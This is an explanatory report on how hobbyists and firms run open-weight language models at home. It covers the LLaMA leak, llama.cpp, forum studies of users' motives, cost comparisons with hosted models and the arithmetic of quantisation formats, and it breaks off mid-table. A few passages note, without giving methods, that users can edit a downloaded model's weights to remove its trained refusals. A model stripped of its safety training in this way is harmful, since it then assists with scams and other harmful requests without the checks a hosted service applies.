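# How people run and adapt open language models on their own computers

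## What a local model is and who runs one

A local model is a language model that runs on hardware its user controls, usually a home computer with a strong graphics card. The model is a file on the user's disk, so it works without an internet connection and stays the same until the user changes it. Most people who use a chatbot instead type into a web page and get replies computed in a data centre, and the company behind the service can switch to a different version overnight.

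Since early 2023, hobbyists, programmers and small firms have developed shared methods for working with model files. They compress models to fit cheap hardware, train them further on their own data, merge several into one and share the results for free. Some deliberately remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and others weaken it by accident.

### What is in the file

Nearly all of the file consists of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. "27B" in a model's name means it has 27 billion weights. Developers commonly publish weights at two bytes each, so a 27B model takes up about 54 GB. To run the model at a decent speed, a graphics card has to hold most of that in its own memory. Few home cards have more than 24 GB, so hobbyists rely on quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits.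 At four bits per weight, the same model takes up about 14 GB.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A rule called the sampler picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because output is generated one token at a time, speed is measured in tokens per second. An English token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so 50 tokens per second is much faster than people usually read.

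Developers train a model in stages. In the first stage, which is usually the most expensive, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may well follow a question with more questions, since the web is full of lists of them. Further training on requests paired with good answers produces an instruction-tuned model, which behaves like an assistant. Developers often publish both. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of the adoption of about 1,500 open models, lists 42.3 million downloads for the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B and 42 million for the instruction-tuned version.

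Safety training also usually comes in the later stages, when the developer teaches the model to decline requests such as help with a scam. A company that hosts a chatbot can add filters, account bans and staff who watch for abuse, but a downloaded model comes with none of these. Its tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, which the user can edit. As Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open AI in the Wild*, earlier research had already shown that people can alter a model until it no longer refuses anything. Developers cannot recall a model after they release it.

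People often call all these models "open source", but most don't qualify. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open source in the stricter sense means that outsiders can also rebuild the model, which requires its training data and training code. Lambert and Brand prefer "open-weight" as the more precise term, since they count any available weights regardless of licence. Lee and colleagues, who studied the forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that users disagreed. Some purists denied the name "open source" to any model that nobody can replicate. Other purists compared weights to the icons in a program, an asset that users supply themselves, and so thought open code for running the model was enough. Pragmatists replied that hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model even with the data and code. That is plainly true for a person with one graphics card, though the training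 data would still let an outsider check what a model had learned from.

Some developers publish a model's weights under a licence that restricts how people may use them, and these restrictions can have legal consequences. When Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026, Constantin (2026) argued in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that the model's licence mattered more than its design under the EU's AI Act.

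### A leak and a laptop

The community takes its name from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released on 24 February 2023 in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta meant the models for researchers, who had to apply for access. Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) noted that Meta had opened the code but not the weights, which is nearly the reverse of today's open-weight releases.

Meta kept the weights back for about a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent, a link for peer-to-peer download, on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. In a talk that AI Engineer has summarised, the programmer Simon Willison recalled that people also got the weights from a BitTorrent link in a proposed change to Meta's code repository. The submitter presented the link as a way to save Meta bandwidth. Fortune (2023) reported that critics of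 open release feared bad actors would now manipulate such tools, while advocates hoped the leak would push developers to build safeguards. Meta said it would continue its open research.

People without a rack of data-centre processors could do little with the weights alone until 10 March, when Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a rewrite of the LLaMA inference code in C and C++ that ran on ordinary computers. A day later Willison (2023) ran the 7B model on a MacBook Pro, after Gerganov's script had cut the weights to four bits each and the file to about 4 GB. *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* describes how he also ran the next size up, 13B, which Meta had said beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. He had expected useful home models to be years away. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) he compared the week to the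 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion the previous August, when developers could first examine the workings of such a system on their own machines.

The forum r/LocalLLaMA, on the discussion site Reddit, started around the same time; the earliest posts that Lee and colleagues collected are from 10 March. It soon expanded beyond Meta's models and now covers any model that runs locally. Later in 2023, two programs let newcomers run models without compiling code. Ollama downloads and starts a model with one typed command, and LM Studio does the same from a desktop window with a search box. Both used llama.cpp to run the models. Willison remembered llama.cpp having about 280 stars when he wrote his set-up notes. Stars are bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub add to projects to show interest. By August 2026, the official llama.cpp site showed 123,500 stars.

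### What people run in late 2026

Thomas Hegghammer, an academic in Oxford whose research material includes jihadi propaganda, spent £1,500 in 2024 on two used Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards with a combined 48 GB of memory. The strongest model they run at a decent speed, above 50 tokens per second, is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026) rates it above any ChatGPT model from before 2025. He estimates that it could do about 70 per cent of what he asks of AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The model takes around 30 seconds to start if it isn't already running, and he cannot always tell beforehand whether it can do a particular task.

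Hegghammer now hardly uses it. The best open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, would need £30,000 to £40,000 of hardware, but data-centre companies host them and charge by the token. He sends nearly all his work to hosted open models. The DeepSeek model he favours costs $0.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Anthropic's Claude Fable. He still does simple bulk work at home, such as checking 3,000 note files for broken links. Open-weight models are therefore not always local models, and the strongest ones mostly run in data centres.

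Others get more out of similar equipment, though the jobs they describe are modest. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes how its author, a hobbyist, uses the same model on a Mac Studio to condense news feeds into a morning digest and to name and file scanned documents. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in June, Gerganov said he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for small maintenance tasks. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) describes a software firm's workstation with two high-end cards, which serves Google's Gemma 4 and a Qwen model to the staff over a private network so that clients' code never leaves that network.

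Users' favourite local models change quickly. In April 2026 Latent Space's *Top Local Models List* (2026), drawn from local-model forums, ranked Qwen 3.5 first and noted strong recent interest in Gemma 4. By late August posts about Qwen 3.8 filled r/LocalLLaMA, and in early November Willison was still writing about running the 27B version on his laptop. On 4 December Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open Qwen4 model. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows modification and commercial use, and that llama.cpp and Ollama support it.

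The "A3B" in the name means that the model activates only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The work per token is therefore closer to that of a small model, but all 35 billion parameters must still fit in memory, which takes about 18 GB at four bits. A quantised copy fits on a consumer card with 24 GB, according to *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next takes the same idea further, with 125 billion parameters and 6 billion active. At four bits it would be too large for Hegghammer's two cards but would fit on a Mac with enough memory.

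Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported in November that Alibaba was keeping its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship closed, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. Companies that rent out large open models lose a model as a result, but hobbyists don't, because the weights would fill about 1,200 GB even at four bits.

### How anyone knows

No company logs what people do with local models, and that privacy is a large part of their appeal. Researchers therefore study their use indirectly, through forum posts, download counts, public code and scans of the internet.

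Forum posts are the best source on why and how people run local models, because posters explain themselves. Lee and colleagues gathered 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, up to January 2025, and read a sample closely. They took the most-commented threads on each topic, which favours vocal users. Half of the 5,647 people in the sample had commented only once. Reddit's users skew young and male, and 99 per cent of this forum's members attach no label to their names that might indicate who they are. The sample also leaves out people who run a model contentedly and never post about it.

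Download counts cover far more cases but give less detail about each. Most come from Hugging Face, the largest site that hosts models. A download there is any request for a model's files, whether it comes from a person or from an automated test that fetches the same small model every night. The 206.8 million downloads that Lambert and Brand report for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct are therefore not a count of its users. Downloads can also undercount users, since a firm can download a model once and serve thousands of people from the copy. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had access to Hugging Face's internal, de-duplicated records, which they consider more precise than the public totals. Even clean counts are most informative about a small number of famous models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports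 that 249 models out of 714,018 accounted for 80 per cent of downloads. Lambert and Brand reasonably exclude copies in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, from their count of adapted models, because these are repackaged copies and would inflate the figures. This leaves a gap for the study of home use, since GGUF files are the ones hobbyists actually run.

Public code on sites such as GitHub shows how people connect models to other software, including the settings they use, but it covers only what people chose to publish. Lee and colleagues found a voice assistant and a phone app, PocketPal, whose makers showed them off first and released the code only after other community members took an interest. A script that someone writes to sort their own scanned letters will probably never be published.

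Internet scans come closest to direct observation. They try addresses and record which ones respond as a model server would. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 320,102 such services in April 2025, of which 155,423 were Ollama and 4,234 were llama.cpp. The total overstates the number of model servers because it includes 24,531 installations of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys that The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days.

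Ordinary home users are mostly absent from both. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so a scanner finds it only if the owner has changed that setting and no firewall blocks the connection. Caktus's workstation would not show up. Many of the machines that do answer are in data centres. Amazon alone hosted 88,257 of the services that Hou and colleagues found. SentinelOne could not determine how many of its hosts were in homes. When sorted by type of network, 56 per cent were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include household internet providers. Under a broader grouping, telecom and residential networks made up 32 per cent, level with the big cloud companies. Scanners also miss services that are not on the expected port, a numbered channel for network connections. Hou and colleagues searched for Ollama on its usual port, but in Censys' *Ollama Drama*,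 an earlier and smaller count, over a quarter of the Ollama servers were on other ports.

The typical local model differs between sources. Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and leads the forum recommendations, yet Llama ranked first on SentinelOne's exposed hosts. Timing explains some of the difference, because the scan ended in 2025 and an unattended server keeps its old model until somebody deletes it. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of downloads, while the most common size on exposed hosts is 8 to 14 billion. People who write up their machines tend to run 27 billion or more, so generalising from their write-ups would overestimate what most local users have. By January 2025, 61,408 people had commented on r/LocalLLaMA, but nobody has a sound figure for how many local users there are beyond that forum's commenters.

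## Why people choose local models and what puts them off

The fullest account of why people run models at home is the r/LocalLLaMA study that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026. The full collection was too large to read closely, so they used topic modelling software to group posts with similar content. They kept 23 of the 56 groups, then took the busiest threads in these and dropped any that dealt only with closed models, operating-system trouble or particular pieces of hardware. That left 134 posts, with 55 on openness and adoption and 79 on how members build on each other's work. One researcher labelled the comments by theme and discussed the labels with the other three.

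The paper bases its thematic findings on 134 posts and 2,270 comments, but its statistics on comment length and participation cover 124 posts and 14,813 comments. The larger comment count is probably every comment under the chosen threads, and the smaller one only the comments that were labeled. The paper does not explain the difference of ten posts.

A study like this can show which reasons people give, but not how common each one is. The label counts depend heavily on the questions in the chosen threads. Dropping the posts on operating systems and hardware probably removed many complaints about installation and cost. People who tried a local model and gave up also have little reason to stay on a forum about local models.

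### Two ideas of openness

The purists who insist on training data and code take their standard from science. One of them, a researcher, complained that not a single paper had been replicable since the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The purists who liken weights to a program's icons argue from software licences, which have never required that users be able to rebuild such assets. Lee and colleagues note that this argument relies on a gap in the standard definition of open source, which doesn't mention such assets. The comparison is also weak because changing a model's weights makes it a different model, which isn't true of changing a program's icons.

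Pragmatists cared about what they could do with a release, and one described the source of a language model as "economically useless" compared with its weights. Most didn't mind commercial limits in licences, because they never expected to earn enough to reach them. They also feared that scorn for partly open models would discourage companies from releasing any.

They recognized that those companies were acting in their own interest. Members pointed out that Meta saved money when outsiders built tools around its models, and that free models made it harder for OpenAI to dominate the market. They accepted these motives as long as both sides benefited. But a company can stop releasing models when its interests change, as Alibaba did with its largest Qwen4 model. The pragmatists would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but without the training data and code they could not train a successor,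 even with funding.

### Reasons for running a model at home

Some members had grown tired of commercial services that kept changing. An early ChatGPT user described prompts that had mostly worked until an update, after which they gave wrong results or none. Another member used an API, which lets programs use a hosted model and charges by the token, and got wildly different answers to identical prompts. A downloaded model can also answer the same prompt in different ways, because the sampler usually picks tokens partly at random. But its owner can turn that randomness off, and nobody else can update the file. The person who opened the *Local LLMs thread* on the Haskell programming language's forum listed the same advantage. Lee and colleagues discuss reliability first, although only 24 comments carry that label, compared with 89 about sensitive data.

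For some users, privacy is a legal matter. One member was working on a tool that lets therapy patients talk to a model when no therapist is available. Another found it easier to run a model locally than to arrange the contract that US health-privacy law requires with an outside processor. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on getting small local models to check their own answers, mentions similar constraints. European law restricts the transfer of health data outside the Union, and the American Bar Association's ethics committee requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its input. McNulty and Copeland report that some clients of their software firm rule out third-party cloud AI entirely in their contracts.

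Other people don't want to hand over their data, or can't always get online. In *Local AI Only?*, darkink (2026) describes working on Mondays from a coffee shop whose Wi-Fi they don't trust. They stay off it and run models offline on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory.

In the adoption half of the study, the most common label was building tools, with 219 comments. One member used a model to sort news feeds by interest before opening them. Another, a software developer who expected AI to threaten the profession, wanted to learn how it worked while it was still new. Members said that owning the hardware made them more willing to try things, because they could repeatedly run a failed experiment without worrying about the bill. Some also wanted a model that would not refuse their requests, often for fiction or role-play.

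### What puts people off

One member asked why a model should be harder to install than Firefox, and gave up after learning that Ollama had no Windows version and had to be started from a terminal. Ollama has since added a Windows version and a desktop window. Running a model for several people is still awkward. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) describes a startup that had trouble routing requests to a model on its own machine and bought a backup power supply to keep the server running through outages. The staff were technically able to use the system, but making it useful took too much effort.

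*When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that the main obstacles were shifting from the limits of what models can do to the difficulty of obtaining and running them. Access and licensing were a major barrier, particularly for Llama models. This doesn't fit well with the pragmatists' view that licence terms rarely matter to individuals.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA disagreed about whether open models were better than proprietary ones. Twelve comments rated open models higher and 11 rated them lower, but the praise for open models was usually for particular tasks, and members generally conceded that they lagged in overall ability. Members were also unhappy with how open models handled less widely spoken languages. A Finnish speaker knew of only one open-weight model that was good at Finnish, and it had more than 300 billion parameters, far too many for a home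 computer.

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested local models on about a million single questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts. The best local model of 2023 handled 23.2 per cent of them successfully. The figure rose to 48.7 per cent for the best model of 2024 and 71.3 per cent for the best of 2025. On the chat questions, a model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, another open-weight model, so these figures don't show how local models compare with ChatGPT. The best model of 2025, gpt-oss-120B, needs more memory than most home computers have. Qwen3-14B, which fits on an ordinary graphics card at four bits, handled 60 per cent.

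The paper's abstract leads with a higher figure, 88.7 per cent. To reach it, a user would have to pick, for every question, whichever of more than 20 local models happened to get it right.

### Twenty dollars or six years

Two members of r/LocalLLaMA calculated whether local inference saves money and reached opposite conclusions. One processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest API would have cost $400. The other estimated that a laptop with Apple's M4 chip, running a 13B model continuously at full speed, would take six years to pay for itself.

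The first calculation leaves out the cost of the hardware. The $380 saving is a clear gain for someone who already owned a suitable graphics card for playing games. Someone who bought a $2,000 card to run models locally would need five or six such jobs to recover the money.

The two members also seem to have used their machines very differently. To produce one token, a graphics card has to read the model's active weights from its memory, which takes most of the time. With each read, it can add a token to many separate texts in little extra time. A person chatting gives the card only one text to work on, while someone processing a large pile of documents can give it hundreds at once. At 50 tokens per second, a good speed for a single chat, writing 8 billion tokens would take five years. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, got 6,894 tokens per second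 from one RTX 5090, a high-end consumer card, by sending an 8B model many short requests together. At that speed, the job would take about two weeks. Their power measurements imply about $12 of electricity, so the member's $20 is believable.

Lee and colleagues quote the six-year estimate without showing the calculation, but it can be roughly reconstructed. At 15 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a 13B model on a basic M4, the laptop would generate 2.8 billion tokens in six years. At GPT-4o mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens, those would be worth about $1,700, close to the price of a basic M4 MacBook Pro. GPT-4o mini is also a fairer comparison for a 13B model than the larger GPT-4o, which the comment appears to name. GPT-4o then cost $10 per million output tokens, so the same output would be worth $28,000 and the laptop would pay for itself within months.

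Knoop and Holtmann give a general formula for the break-even time:

days to break even = hardware price ÷ (tokens per day × saving per token)

Each token generated at home saves the API price minus the cost of electricity. Knoop and Holtmann compare a $2,000 RTX 5090 with GPT-5 nano, a cheap OpenAI model, at $0.23 per million tokens. The card pays for itself in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but takes 24 years at 1 million. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) uses the example of a person who has 100 exchanges a day with an assistant, each with a 300-token reply. That is 30,000 tokens a day, and by the same formula the card would take 800 years to pay off. Electricity barely matters at this level of use, since the most and least efficient models in that study differed by about €2 a year. Knoop and Holtmann claim in their abstract that hardware breaks even in under four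 months at 30 million tokens a day, but against GPT-5 nano only the cheapest card they tested, at $500, does so.

A few jobs produce enough tokens for a local machine to pay for itself. In *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026), a small model on a laptop graphics card classified sensor readings. For 100,000 readings a day, the electricity would cost about six cents a day, compared with $32.10 for GPT-5.4 mini through the API. At that rate, a $2,000 machine would pay for itself in about two months. But the software also has to support the model. In *I Built a Local LLM Rig to Escape API Bills*, Kim needed to extract data from thousands of filings. The home machine handled live requests well, but vLLM, a program for serving many requests at once, didn't support the compressed model Kim wanted to use, so Kim sent the batch work to OpenAI.

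### Renting an open model instead

In October 2026 Hegghammer argued that hosted open models had removed most of the reason to buy hardware. Running a model locally had seemed the way to avoid paying the big AI companies' prices and giving them access to his data. Now independent data-centre companies serve open-weight models that he estimates are only three to six months behind the best commercial ones, for a tenth to a twentieth of the price. The gap between his home model and the large ones also widened in late 2025, when agents became common and many weak models proved bad at using tools.

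Hosts can charge so little because they batch requests from many customers all day. On Hacker News, a commenter replying to openclawai calculated that running DeepSeek V3.2 through a host at 20 tokens per second, nonstop for a month, would cost about $19, and guessed that the electricity for a home machine able to run it would cost more. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy when processing 64 requests at once as when processing one.

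Buying equivalent equipment makes little sense for one person. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware for Kimi K2, a predecessor of the K3 model that Hegghammer mentions, at $240,000. It assumes a capacity of about 507 million tokens a month, based on eight-hour working days, so the hardware costs nearly $8 per million tokens over five years, before electricity. darkink found hosts charging between $1.50 and $4.50 for some open models. Hegghammer estimates £30,000 to £40,000 for such a machine, presumably assuming cheaper cards and heavier compression, but even that is far more than most hobbyists can afford.

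Hegghammer's case is harder to make on privacy. He trusts a European host, TensorX, with his taxes, emails and diary because it promises not to store conversations, though he grants that a local machine would be more secure. Micah Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, recommends a host called Maple, which costs $20 a month and requires no technical knowledge. Maple runs its models inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor meant to keep even the host from reading what passes through. This offers more protection than a promise not to store data, but customers still have to trust the chip's design and the host's setup.

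Hegghammer also raises fairness, arguing that if privacy requires expensive hardware, only well-off people will have it. He would rather see shared services, which he thinks make better use of money, just as large solar farms do compared with panels on individual roofs. A shared service need not be commercial. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), for example, examines how Dutch universities host models for their own staff and students.

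Others who have weighed the same choice still keep a model at home. darkink concedes that saving money is not the best argument for it, having cancelled a Claude subscription and spent less than a dollar in several weeks with a company that hosts open models. Unlike a hosted model, a local one works offline and sends nothing to anyone. August (2026), in *Local LLMs Can Work Better Than Claude, At Least For Some*, says the decision comes down to how much someone will pay for independence. Vonk (2026), in *Local model or cloud*, keeps sensitive material and anything that needs a quick response on the laptop, and sends jobs that must run overnight to the cloud.

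Sagrista Selles, in *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, suspected that DeepSeek V4 Flash was heavily subsidised at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. If so, prices could rise, and owning hardware would protect people from the increase. But batching explains much of the low price without any subsidy, and several hosts can compete to serve the same open-weight model.

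Businesses with steady work can do better than individuals. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) reports that a workstation graphics card paid for itself in two or three months at a small software company. Ellis still wouldn't leave the model unsupervised, because it can loop endlessly and make things up, especially when heavily compressed. The startup in *Create Your Own Work Stack* had less to gain. It spent $325 a month on commercial AI and moved about a third of that work to its own machine, which cost $10 to $30 a month to run. By those figures it saved $60 to $110 a month, before paying for the hardware and setup time.

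On price, Hegghammer is right about most individuals. His argument is weaker for people whose clients forbid outside processing, or who need a model to stay exactly as it is, since a host can withdraw one. He is also reluctant to use the local model because he often can't tell in advance whether it will manage a task. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated software that chooses the model, sending easy questions to small local models and the rest to a large one in a data centre. When it chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, it cut costs by 59 per cent compared with sending everything to the large model. But the simulation assumed that every question sent to the wrong model ended up with the large one, whereas a person at home has to notice a bad answer before trying the large model.

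### After January 2025

The forum data end on 30 January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best commercial ones. People still choose local models for the same reasons, judging by what darkink, the Haskell users and Caktus wrote in 2026. The complaints about weak models are the most out of date. Böckeler writes in *Viability of local models for coding* (2026) that she had avoided local models for some time after repeated disappointments, but tried them again in mid-2026 because so many people reported progress. In the rankings of *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, Gemma 4 31B scores 39 and takes 17 GB at four bits, while gpt-oss-120B, the best local model in the 2025 test by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, scores 33 and takes 63 GB.

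Hardware prices have become a bigger deterrent. In April 2026 the person who asked *Is it worthwhile to run local LLMs for coding today?* was buying a new laptop because of the sharp rise in memory prices, which they called the "memorypocalypse". Knoop and Holtmann had put a 32 GB Nvidia card at $2,000 in January. By December darkink's local shop was charging $3,700 for a 32 GB card of the same generation, though another 32 GB card started at $1,300. At $3,700, with API prices unchanged, the break-even time at 30 million tokens a day rises from 292 days to about 540.

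## How a model is shrunk to fit a home computer

Memory limits both which models a home computer can run and how fast it runs them, since the processor reads every active weight for each token. A short formula gives the room a model needs:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

A 27B model needs 27 GB at 8 bits per weight and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The upper limit on its speed, in tokens per second, is the rate at which the graphics card reads its memory divided by the size of the weights. An RTX 3090 reads about 936 GB a second, so it could generate at most 69 tokens a second with the 4-bit version. The 8-bit version is too big for one RTX 3090, and two working in sequence could generate at most 35 tokens a second.

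The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists measured speeds for Llama-3.1-8B but doesn't identify the machine used. At 16 bits, the file is 14.96 GiB (a GiB is about 7 per cent more than a GB), and the machine wrote 29 tokens a second. With Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit version, the file is 4.58 GiB and the machine wrote 72 tokens a second. The file is 3.3 times smaller but only 2.5 times faster, partly because the processor has to turn the compact codes back into ordinary numbers before using them. Going below four bits adds little speed. The smallest version listed is 1.87 GiB, and with it the machine wrote 80 tokens a second. The machine read the user's prompt more slowly with Q4_K_M than at 16 bits, at 822 tokens a second compared with 923. It processes many prompt tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic limits prompt reading more than memory does.

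Speed falls sharply once a model no longer fits on the graphics card. Iwan Kawrakow, who designed many of llama.cpp's formats, gave an example in the notes to llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*. On an RTX 4080, a 30B model in a 2-bit format took about 56 milliseconds per token. A 65B model fitted only partly on the card, with the rest in the computer's main memory, and took about 330 milliseconds per token. Without the card, the 65B model took 470 milliseconds per token.

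A long conversation needs memory of its own. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, and uses them again when it processes later tokens. The runtime keeps these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each of which adds 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per token, normally at two bytes each:

2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

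A conversation of 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 words, therefore takes 4 GiB, almost as much as the Q4_K_M file. Runtimes can store the cache at lower precision too. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser version of llama.cpp that reserves all its memory at start-up, because some browsers limit each tab's memory and a program that keeps allocating more can crash.

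### Rounding weights in blocks

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number and a multiplier, called the scale, that it shares with its neighbours. Q4_0, one of llama.cpp's oldest formats, works on blocks of 32 weights. The converter divides the largest absolute weight in the block by 8 to get the scale. It then divides every weight by the scale and rounds to a whole number from −8 to 7, a range of 16 values that fits in four bits. To use the model, the runtime multiplies each whole number by the scale.

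A block of four weights is enough to show the arithmetic. The largest is −0.80, so the scale is 0.1:

| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.47 | 4.7 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Rounding can move a weight by at most half the scale, or 0.05 in this example. If the −0.80 had been −2.40, the scale would have been 0.3, and the 0.12 would have rounded to zero. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block, so using small blocks limits how many weights are affected. Each extra bit cuts the average squared error to about a quarter, according to an approximation in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026).

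The scale also takes up space. A block of thirty-two 4-bit weights takes 128 bits, and its 16-bit scale brings the total to 144, or 4.5 bits per weight. The same calculation gives 8.5 bits per weight for Q8_0, the 8-bit version, and llama.cpp lists 8.5008 for a real file.

Q4_0 uses its range poorly when the weights in a block fall mostly on one side of zero. If they all lie between 0.2 and 0.5, half of the 16 values are negative and go unused. Q4_1 fixes this by also storing an offset, which the runtime adds after multiplying by the scale. The offset takes another 16 bits per block and raises the total to 5 bits per weight.

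### Why a "4-bit" file averages nearer five bits

K-quants, the most common formats today, make the scales and offsets cheaper. *QATFactory* (2026), a paper on training models to suit particular formats, sets out the 4-bit one, Q4_K. It groups 256 weights into a super-block of eight ordinary blocks. Each block still has its own scale and offset, but at 6 bits each, and two 16-bit numbers for the whole super-block convert them back to full size. That gives:

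- 256 weights × 4 bits = 1,024 bits
- 8 blocks × (6 + 6) bits = 96 bits
- 2 × 16 bits = 32 bits

The total is 1,152 bits, again exactly 4.5 per weight. Q4_K therefore has offsets like Q4_1 in the space of Q4_0.

A file labelled Q4_K_M is bigger than one entirely in Q4_K because llama.cpp keeps the parts that suffer most from rounding at higher precision. The last letter (S, M or L) indicates how much of the file is kept that way. In llama.cpp's *Quantization imrovements for k_quants*, storing some weights in the first two layers at 6 bits made a small 4-bit Llama 2 file less than 1 per cent larger and measurably improved the model's predictions.

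Llama-3.1-8B in Q4_K_M averages 4.89 bits per weight. Kurt's text gives about 4.5 for the same format, but Kurt's file sizes also work out to 4.89. The figure varies a little between models, and *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) lists 4.85 for a 3B model. The gap between the stated figure and the file's average is wider for Q2_K. Hugging Face's *quant descriptions* put the basic format at 2.625 bits, while the Llama-3.1-8B file averages 3.16.

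These differences matter when choosing a model for a particular card. At 4.89 bits per weight, a 27B model takes 16.5 GB, compared with 13.5 GB at exactly 4 bits. A 35B model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B takes about 21 GB, which leaves only a few gigabytes of a 24 GB card for the cache.

Converters can also reduce errors in the weights that most affect the model's output. A llama.cpp tool first runs the original model on sample text and records which weights receive strong inputs, since errors in those weights change the output most. The converter uses this record, called an importance matrix, to choose scales that keep errors small on those weights while allowing larger errors on others, without changing the file size. llama.cpp's documentation marks the option "highly recommended". The choice of sample text can matter at very low precision. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating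 Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, cite a study of coding models in which 4-bit versions lost little performance, while 2-bit and 3-bit versions benefited from samples of code.

I-quants, whose names start with IQ, are a separate family that people often confuse with importance matrices. The converter takes a small group of weights, usually eight, finds the closest match in a fixed table of patterns and stores that pattern's position in the table, rather than rounding each weight on its own. This makes files of around two bits per weight possible. The saving is modest at about four bits, where Llama-3.1-8B takes up 4.17 GiB in IQ4_XS and 4.58 GiB in Q4_K_M.

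All these methods compress a finished model. A developer can instead simulate the rounding during training, so that the model learns to work with it. The Bonsai models, for example, use one bit per weight and one scale for every 128 weights. A hobbyist can download such a model but can't easily make one, because this training takes far more computing power than converting a finished model. Kurt's conversions of an 8B model each took less than 45 seconds on a large server.

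### What compression costs in ability

For most of llama.cpp's history, people had little systematic evidence to help them choose between formats. In January 2026 Kurt converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 13 formats and tested each version on school maths problems (GSM8K), everyday reasoning, following instructions, general knowledge and resistance to common misconceptions. The table shows the main results, along with bits per weight and speeds from llama.cpp's list.

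| Format | File size (MiB) | Bits per weight | GSM8K (%) | Average of five tests (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F16 (original) | 15,317 | 16.0 | 77.6 | 69.5 | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8,138 | 8.5 | 77.5 | 69.4 | 51 |
| Q6_K | 6,283 | 6.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 59 |
| Q5_K_M | 5,460 | 5.7 | 78.5 | 69.4 | 67 |
| Q4_K_M | 4,685 | 4.9 | 77.4 | 69.2 | 72 |
| Q4_K_S | 4,468 | 4.7 | 77.3 | 69.2 | 77 |
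| Q3_K_L | 4,114 | 4.3 | 74.1 | 68.8 | 69 |
| Q3_K_M | 3,825 | 4.0 | 73.2 | 68.1 | 72 |
| Q3_K_S | 3,487 | 3.6 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 70 |

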